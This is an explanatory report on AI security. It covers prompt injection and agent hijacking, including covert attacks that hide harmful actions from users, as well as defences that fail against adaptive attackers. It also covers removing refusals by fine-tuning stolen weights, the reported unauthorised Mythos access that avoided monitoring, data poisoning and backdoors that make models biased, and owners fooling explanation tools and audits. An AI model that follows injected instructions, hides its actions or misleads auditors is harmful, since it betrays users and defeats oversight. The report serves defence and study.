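Security engineers have learned to block some of these routes of attack almost completely. One is SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, gives its history in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for something like a name, and a badly written site passes it to the database as an instruction. The attacker may then be able to read or change the whole database.

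These attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of leaks led to better habits and default settings. They are now rare on websites because parameterised queries prevent them. The site sends its own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command.

There is plenty of evidence that criminals and states use ordinary intrusions, including the attacks on the Saudi plant, the Polish energy sites and the Mexican government bodies. Those attackers broke into conventional computers, so the cases do not show how often anyone takes over an AI system this way. But AI systems run on much the same software and depend on the same passwords. Developers seem to take the risk seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the company's most capable released model.

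### Changing what a running model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read, which requires no password or influence over training. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction to approve them in their CV, and the model follows it. NIST, the American standards institute, also calls the technique agent hijacking, because an agent that follows such instructions lets the attacker use its tools. The attacker gains access to whatever the agent can reach, usually for the length of one task.

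A user may not notice that an agent has been hijacked, since most people read its final reply and not the long record of its actions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often attackers could hijack an agent and hide the attack. Their data came from a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, which Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies. Each participant controlled one piece of text, such as an e-mail, a web page or a code comment, in a task already under way, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of that action.

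In one scenario, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A fake marketing message makes the assistant mark a contract deadline warning as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they showed no sign of running out of ideas.

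The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000 attacks. Successes made up about 3 per cent of all attempts but nearly 13 per cent of submissions. Neither figure is the chance that a given agent will be successfully attacked on a given day.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But a real attacker can reach many victims at once. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report of test results released with the model) that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. An attack that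 worked on only 0.2 per cent of agents would hijack 2,000 of them if a million read the page.

Outside the competition, researchers have repeatedly hijacked products already on sale. Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Amazon's assistant, for example, and Dziemian and colleagues cite several other cases. These demonstrations show that the weakness exists in real products, but the people who found it were looking for it in order to report it. David C writes that prompt injection attacks are "regularly reported" in systems that use generative AI. Neither competitions nor demonstrations can show how often criminals succeed.

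### Defences that failed once the attackers adapted

An attacker who poisons training data has to act before the developer does, but one who uses prompt injection can study the developer's defence after its release, for as long as they like. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most published tests ignore this. Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program, without adapting either to the defence.

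A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They attacked the defences with programs that propose a text, measure how close it came to working, and use the result to improve the next one. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attackers had plenty of computing power, because the team considered a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

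Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them:

- Two defences arrange or mark the text in a prompt to keep the model on its proper task. Old attacks beat them as little as 1 per cent of the time, and the adapted ones more than 95 per cent.
- Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to resist known attacks, went from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.
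- Four filters look for attacks in what the model reads. Three failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent.
- A defence called MELON runs the task twice, the second time with a hidden dummy request, and compares the agent's actions. It failed 76 per cent of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95 per cent against attackers who knew how it worked.

These numbers are higher than the 3 per cent in the competition because they mostly count targets that attackers broke after a long search, while the 3 per cent counts single attempts. On a selection of the targets, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together broke every one.

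Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This is useful because not every attacker has the computing power and time for a more sophisticated attack.

The experiment shows that rarely failing against old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will hold against new ones. It does not give a failure rate for any agent on sale, because the 12 defences were not the complete protection of a commercial product and some of the attacks used information an outsider might not have, such as a filter's confidence score. By the team's own standard, testing can never prove a defence robust, and the best evidence it can provide is that serious attempts to break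 the defence failed.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Developers have since made large gains. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives the following results with the model's extended reasoning switched on. A scenario counts as "broken" if at least one attempt succeeded. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario in the first two rows and ten in the third.

| Claude Opus 5's task | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
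|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far worse. Without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded in 7.03 per cent of coding attempts and 31.5 per cent of browsing attempts.

The first two rows also show that similar averages can hide different patterns of weakness. Attackers succeeded at almost the same rate in both tests, but all of the roughly 15 successes in the screen-operating test came from a single scenario, while the approximately 45 successes in the coding test were spread over a third of the scenarios. An operator could avoid the one vulnerable task in the screen-operating test, but would find it much harder to work around the weaknesses in the coding test.

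The zeros in the browsing row have attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result "a big deal". Anthropic calls the safeguards behind it auto mode. One layer inspects incoming content for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both. Two different checks are better than two copies of the same one, but Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could still get through when several filters were combined with the model's own resistance.

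Zero successes in 1,290 attempts, ten at each of 129 scenarios, is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2 per cent, even if every attempt was independent. That rate would be very good for one user but less reassuring for a company running millions of tasks.

A perfect score may also not hold up in later tests. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had broken through in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. By July, Anthropic reported that attacks had succeeded against its later model, Opus 4.8, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The later model may have been weaker, but a better attacker or harder scenarios seem at least as likely to explain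 the result. Even in July, the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5.

OpenAI also reports progress, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In the company's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent, or about 18 times fewer failures. OpenAI generates those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train the model. On an outside test by Gray Swan, the success rate for attackers with 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent against Astra, a roughly threefold improvement. The difference in improvement may arise partly because the two tests count different things, but a model would also be expected to do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

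Anthropic used a related Gray Swan test and reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's used 1,810 from a longer period, so the results do not show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to hijack as Astra. OpenAI's set was probably harder, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 per cent on it and 20.0 per cent on Anthropic's. Both sets are fixed lists of attacks that people devised earlier against other models. Nasr and colleagues distrust such lists, and Anthropic makes the same criticism. The company had planned a live contest against Opus 5, but was still setting it up when it published the card.

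An attack's chance of success also depends on the route it takes. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks sent directly through the chat, but more often when they came through tools and outside content. A company that tests its agent only through the chat would therefore miss the routes where attacks succeed more often.

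### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

David C's argument rests on how language models process text, so it does not depend on any particular success rate. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query keeps them apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Nothing inside the model marks some text as instructions and other text as data. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, or put labels around untrusted text, but the model treats the labels as more text to take into account. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

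He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

The results for Claude Opus 5 are compatible with this argument, which is that current models have no mechanism that rules the attack out. The success rate can still fall, and training and filters have clearly made hijacking rarer. But they cannot give the assurance that a parameterised query gives, which covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The argument could stop applying if somebody builds models that separate instructions from data, which is perhaps why David C writes "may" and refers to current models.

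Engineers can state the conditions under which a parameterised query works reliably, and those conditions include input from a hostile user. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model. At most, engineers can report that certain attackers rarely succeeded when given a certain number of attempts.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

David C therefore recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attack will sometimes succeed. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged person tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can use. If the outcome would be intolerable, the job may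 not be suitable for a language model.

The safeguards he favours are ordinary program code around the model. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a separate program rejects any payment above £500 or to an account that is not on an approved list. An injection may cause the agent to attempt a £50,000 payment to a stranger, but the program will block it regardless of the attacker's wording, because it checks the payment without processing the attacker's text. The limit still depends on conventional security to protect the code and accounts that enforce it. Some designers also have a person approve important actions, which creates other difficulties.

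David C takes a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A company would not let a stranger delete its files, so an agent reading a stranger's e-mail should not be able to delete those files either.

The rule makes agents less useful. If a customer e-mails an invoice and the user wants the agent to read it and pay it, the agent loses the power to pay as soon as it opens the message. According to The Record, the person behind one such proposal accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Looser limits keep agents more useful but let more attacks through. The competition's organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's legitimate work. An assistant that sorts e-mail needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only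 that permission to make the user miss the deadline. A coding agent has to be able to change the code, so it can also insert a backdoor.

Monitoring can catch some attacks that the limits don't prevent. David C advises operators to record what the model reads and writes and which tools it uses. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

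Limiting a model's privileges helps least when its answer is what causes the harm. Even if the recruiter took away all the model's tools, the candidate with the hidden sentence would still get a high score.

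## What happens to safeguards and oversight when a model is stolen or used without permission?

A payment limit restrains an AI agent only while the agent runs on computers that enforce the limit. Someone who copies the model's weights can run the model elsewhere without the limit. If someone instead uses a login to the developer's service without permission, the developer still runs the model and can cut off their access.

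### Where the safeguards are

Refusal training changes a model's weights, but most other safeguards are separate from the weights. Filters and monitoring run alongside the model, and the developer's staff can ban an account. The developer also decides who gets a new model first, and can correct or withdraw it later.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After someone copies the weights | After someone gets an ordinary login |
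|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present at first, but the thief can train them out | Still work, apart from jailbreaks |
| Filters | Around the model | Gone | Still work |
| Monitoring | Around the model | Gone | Still works, but may mistake the intruder for a customer |
| Account bans | Around the model | Useless | Work once the developer identifies the account |
| Staged release | In the organisation | Has failed for the thief and anyone the thief shares the copy with | Has failed for the intruder |
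| Correction and withdrawal | In the organisation | Do not reach the copy | Still work |

The last column would look much worse for an administrator's login, which might let an intruder switch off the filters or copy the weights.

Much can depend on safeguards outside a model's weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5 is generally available and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Fable 5's classifiers (programs that recognise certain kinds of request) also block more than those on Mythos 5. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without either model's classifiers.

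Developers are still building safeguards that run outside the model. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data. Systems like this cannot monitor a stolen copy running on the thief's own computers.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can no longer oversee the stolen copy, because the developer can neither see what it is doing nor stop it. The thief may be able to do both, and so have the epistemic access and causal power that an overseer needs, but is unlikely to have fitting intentions. If someone uses a stolen login instead, the developer can still intervene but may not know that there is a reason to.

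### Training the refusals out

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Developers use it to train a model to refuse some requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to train the model to comply instead. This takes far less work than building a model, because the model already contains the knowledge and only the refusals have to change.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so even a customer's login can be enough to remove safeguards if the developer sells fine-tuning. The developer can inspect a customer's examples and delete the altered model, but it can do neither when someone fine-tunes a stolen copy.

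Later models still have this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The testers did not need to do this. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

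Researchers have tried to make models that resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test for such work, covering 21 open-weight models, including variants that other teams had hardened. For each model and tampering method, it searches for the settings that make the model most harmful, excluding any that lower the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10 per cent. This limit is sensible because a thief wants a model that is both compliant and capable, so a defence succeeds if tampering ruins the model. The search matters because a defence that withstands one choice of settings may fail against the next, just as the prompt injection defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

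Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt, so the method offers less protection against a thief who already has the right documents. It is also less suited to hacking than to biology, because much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model a worse programmer.

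If this kind of filtering also works in larger models, it would be the only safeguard discussed here that a thief could not easily undo. For now, a developer who relies on trained refusals should assume that a thief will remove them.

### How hard are the weights to steal?

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, explains. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

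- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers.
- Level 5: the same states when the model is one of their top priorities.

The levels describe attackers, so a developer's level can fall if attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. The levels also make vague promises easier to compare, since "We protect our weights" could mean protection against an amateur hacker or against a foreign intelligence service.

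Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them makes them slow to steal. Anthropic described such limits for its own weights in 2025. If a model takes up one terabyte and an intruder can send out one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying the whole model would take more than 11 days, during which somebody may notice. The limit doesn't help if the weights are also on a laptop. *Security*, a talk on data centres, mentions that researchers' own machines sometimes still hold weights, although the speaker expects developers to confine weights to data centres.

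Developers' published commitments mostly concern measures like these. Google DeepMind's framework for dangerous capabilities has tied some of its recommendations to RAND's levels. But outsiders cannot tell from a list of measures, such as the encryption and access controls in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which attackers those measures would stop. To check, they need access of their own, which is a further risk. Coverage is also sometimes incomplete. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a formal system for monitoring the company's own use of its models, but part of that monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters. Insiders belong to level 3, so such gaps matter well before a developer has to worry about states.

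A rival can also gain by stealing the methods and design knowledge behind a model instead of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to attack it. Someone could pick up some of these insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on outgoing data would not catch them. Anyone who used them to train a new model would have no refusals to remove, because the model would not have been trained to refuse.

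### The Mythos case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. It offered the model to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it regularly.

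One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located online. They based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool.

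If these accounts are right, a login meant for other work also gave access to the restricted model, provided the user knew its address. That would be a weakness in permissions, and exploiting it required no clever attack on the model itself.

The evidence that the group got in is fairly good but comes from few people. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* mentions screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no sign that the access went any further or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, a trade publication, the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities.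 The claim that they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models comes from the same unnamed source, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights, although the word "leaked" in the headline might suggest it. The case therefore belongs in the last column of the table. Staged release failed on the first day. The refusals and filters presumably still applied, and Anthropic could cut the group off once it knew which account to close.

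Monitoring is harder to judge. The group reportedly asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites, and Tom's Hardware suggests they did so to avoid Anthropic's attention. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks would not flag a request for a web page. Detecting the group from such requests would require an ordinary security check of whether the account's activity fits its owner. Anthropic said it was investigating a "report", which suggests but does not prove that its own monitoring had not found the group first.

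David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access. His reasoning is sound. If each of 2,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of letting a stranger in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. Lindner also said that if a random forum had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and a contractor's carelessness is weak evidence of what a foreign state has done.

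The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that unauthorised users could set off a loss-of-control incident by accident. A partner company can appoint someone to watch what the model does, but people hiding their use have a reason not to report a mistake.

### When similar weights are free to download

This effort may seem pointless if a thief can wait a few months and download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than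 the closed model's.

On these figures, someone who steals an ordinary commercial model on its release day gains roughly four to six months over someone who waits for a comparable open model. If the theft takes three months, the advantage shrinks to between one and three months. The open model may also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

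Publishing weights also has benefits that theft does not. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that nobody can withdraw. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

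The objection shows that one developer's security cannot protect the public from an ability that another developer gives away. It does not show that safeguards survive without security, because an open release deliberately gives up nearly all the safeguards in the table. AISI emphasises that this loss is permanent.

How much protection remains depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities. In AISI's hacking tests, they trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber.

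Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so those models have no scores to count. The second reason matters more here. Mythos Preview was one of two closed models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match them. A thief who stole such a model would gain abilities that no downloadable model had at the time, and open models might take much longer than four months to match them.

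These measurements could overstate or understate the lag. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple, standardised set-ups instead of the software they normally work in, but neither problem eliminates the lag.

A few months are valuable only if defenders use them. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and a criminal who gets a similar model later will not find those flaws in an updated browser. But the update has to reach people first. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each when the fixes were public but not yet in users' browsers.

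The makers of open models have started to accept that delaying a release can help. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent software flaws, but many hospitals would need longer just to install the updates.

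## Do fairness and accountability depend on security?

Accountability depends on security more than fairness does. An investigator cannot hold anyone to account using records that anyone could have changed, whereas a system can become unfair without anyone attacking it. The cyber agencies list fairness, but not accountability, among the properties that need security, although Cisco counts accountability as part of AI security.

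A system is unfair to a group if it puts the group's members at an unjustified disadvantage. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this, and one is the difference in error rates between groups. For people applying for loans, the error that matters most is refusing someone who would have repaid. The measure is then:

gap = share of good borrowers refused in the minority − share of good borrowers refused in the majority

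*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent measure, comparing the shares of good borrowers accepted, which gives a gap of the same size.

### Three altered records

A hypothetical lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans. The model sorts people into profiles and approves everyone with a given profile if more than half of the past borrowers with that profile repaid. One profile occurs only among members of a minority group. Of the 100 past borrowers with this profile, 52 repaid, so the model approves everyone who has it.

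An intruder changes three of those repayments to defaults. The model now counts 49 repayments and 51 defaults, and refuses everyone with that profile. If the next 10,000 applicants are just like the past borrowers, the results might be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, majority | 450 of 4,500 (10%) | 450 of 4,500 (10%) |
| Good borrowers refused, minority | 50 of 500 (10%) | 102 of 500 (20.4%) |
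| Gap | 0 | 10.4 percentage points |
| Correct decisions overall | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 8,996 of 10,000 (89.96%) |

The model makes 52 new mistakes by refusing people who would have repaid, and corrects 48 old ones by no longer lending to people who would have defaulted. These almost cancel out, so a lender that checks only accuracy would see nothing wrong, even though a good borrower in the minority is now twice as likely to be turned down.

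The example makes the intruder's task easier because the intruder happened to find a profile on the edge between approval and refusal. Attacks on real data have needed far more than three records.

### Experiments on simple models

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote a program that searches for training records that make a model treat two groups more differently. It starts with a mislabelled record, works out how a model trained on it would behave, and adjusts the record's other details to increase the difference in treatment. It repeats this until further changes have little effect.

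They tested it on records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict who will be arrested again within two years. Poisoning made the models more unfair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. The attack also worked when the program had no access to the real model and used a substitute instead. But once the poisoned records exceeded about 20 per cent, this version of the attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy so much that the operator could easily have noticed.

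Mehrabi and colleagues also used a simpler method, which placed false records next to real ones from the same group but with the opposite outcome. In German credit data, for example, they would surround the record of a woman with good credit with false records of nearly identical women with bad credit, and surround the record of a man with bad credit with false records of nearly identical men with good credit. They used only false records that an anomaly detector would accept.

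Both teams also tried an existing attack designed to reduce accuracy, and it did much less damage to fairness. A saboteur who just wants to break a model is therefore unlikely to make it very unfair by accident. But a defender who watches only for falling accuracy may miss an attack on fairness. According to *Adversarial Bias* (2025), the newer fairness attack it presents may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. For example, a lender that compares only men and women would not notice an attack on older applicants.

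The main reason for caution about these results is the amount of poisoned data used. Some of Mehrabi and colleagues' tests used as many false records as genuine ones. An outsider would struggle to add that many to a bank's files unnoticed, but a data supplier might manage it.

### Experiments on language models

Later attacks on language models have needed a smaller share of the data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) exploited the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, making them refuse harmless requests too, but only those about chosen people. The poison was in an adapter, a small add-on file that customises a model. Developers often download adapters shared by strangers.

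With 1 per cent of its training data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23 per cent of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but hardly any of the same questions from other patients. In a second test, a CV-screening system rejected 27 per cent of suitable candidates from Stanford University, which the team had chosen as the target. It rejected 2 per cent when the team changed only the name of the university.

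Defences worked poorly. A detector that recognised other kinds of poisoned adapter classified all ten of the team's adapters as clean. Filters for harmful output miss the refusals because a refusal contains nothing harmful. Further training on unrelated material weakened the bias, but one model still refused about 27 per cent of requests concerning men after 150 training passes through questions about cricket.

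The experiment used small open models that are now old, and the team built the chatbot and the CV screening system for it. Refusals are easier to notice in the chatbot than in the screening system. A patient sees the refusal, but not that other patients get an answer. In the screening system, the model refuses while writing a summary that another step then scores, so the candidate learns only that they did not get the job.

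An attacker can also make a model's answers more biased without changing its training data. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) reports an attack on the documents that a model looks up before it answers. All four models tested gave more biased answers under this attack. GPT-4o-mini had the best fairness score beforehand, but its answers still became much more biased, so a good result on an ordinary fairness test is weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack.

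*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with a model's internal calculations while the model runs. The attack raised the share of stigmatising answers on one test from 17.6 to 58.1 per cent and took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, comparing the model file with its published fingerprint would not detect it. However, the attacker needs control of the software that runs the model, and ordinary security can keep outsiders from getting that control.

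An attacker can also tamper with a model so that it shows bias only when a trigger is present. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) examines one such model, which shifts image search results towards men or towards women. As with other backdoors, an audit that left out the trigger would miss the bias.

### When the owner hides the bias

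Most of these experiments treat the owner of the system as the victim. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the model's builder is the attacker and passes a slanted model on to others. They use "bias" to mean a hostile or flattering tone about a topic such as a politician or a company, not unequal error rates. In more than 1,000 evaluations, the two defences they tested could reduce the slant, but either made the model considerably worse or needed a lot of computing power.

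Owners also have a motive to hide bias they did not plant. A bank that learns its model is unfair can repair it, which costs money, or make it look fair. Research on manipulated explanations is mostly about making unfair models look fair.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. The tools change some details of one person's case and measure how the model's answer changes. If changing the person's race often changes the answer, the explanation lists race as important. But many of the altered cases don't resemble any real person's, and a program can learn to recognise them.

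Slack and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants by race alone but switched to a feature unrelated to race whenever it detected an artificial case. The explanation tools measured mostly the second behaviour, so their explanations made the model look unbiased. In the researchers' scenario, a company deceives customers and regulators to get a biased model approved.

An owner can also offer a simpler model as an explanation of the real one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for short lists of rules that imitate the real model but look fairer. It gives each list a penalty and prefers lists with low ones:

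penalty = (1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The owner chooses a value of β between 0 and 1, which sets how much looking fair counts relative to being accurate. Another parameter, λ, sets how strongly the program favors short lists.

A stand-in for a model can match nearly all of its decisions and still hide a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 majority applicants and 250 of 500 minority applicants. A list of rules that copies every decision except 50 minority refusals, which it turns into approvals, matches the model in 95 per cent of cases but approves 60 per cent of each group.

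In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such stand-ins could also excuse later unfair decisions, beyond the cases they were built to explain. They expect detection to be difficult in practice and suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among accurate stand-ins. If it varies a lot, an owner can more easily pick one that looks fair.

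An organisation can hide discrimination without writing a program to do it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, but instead it tells her that she would have got it with twice the income. That may well be true, and it gives her no reason to complain.

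Testing the model directly avoids misleading explanations, but an owner who recognises the test can change the answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows how an owner can do this by finding the fair set of answers closest to the real ones. The manipulation is hard to detect when only a few answers change.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a way to make cheating harder. The auditor asks for decisions on many cases and uses cryptography to hide which of them will count. An owner that could look fair by changing ten answers in a known sample of 200 would have to change about 1,000 if the sample could be any 200 out of 20,000, which increases its chance of getting caught.

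A company's security team would not normally see this as its job, because its threat model assumes that attackers come from outside the company, whereas for an auditor the possible attacker is the company itself. Better passwords and firewalls at the bank protect the misleading explanation as much as they protect the model.

### How much unfairness can security prevent?

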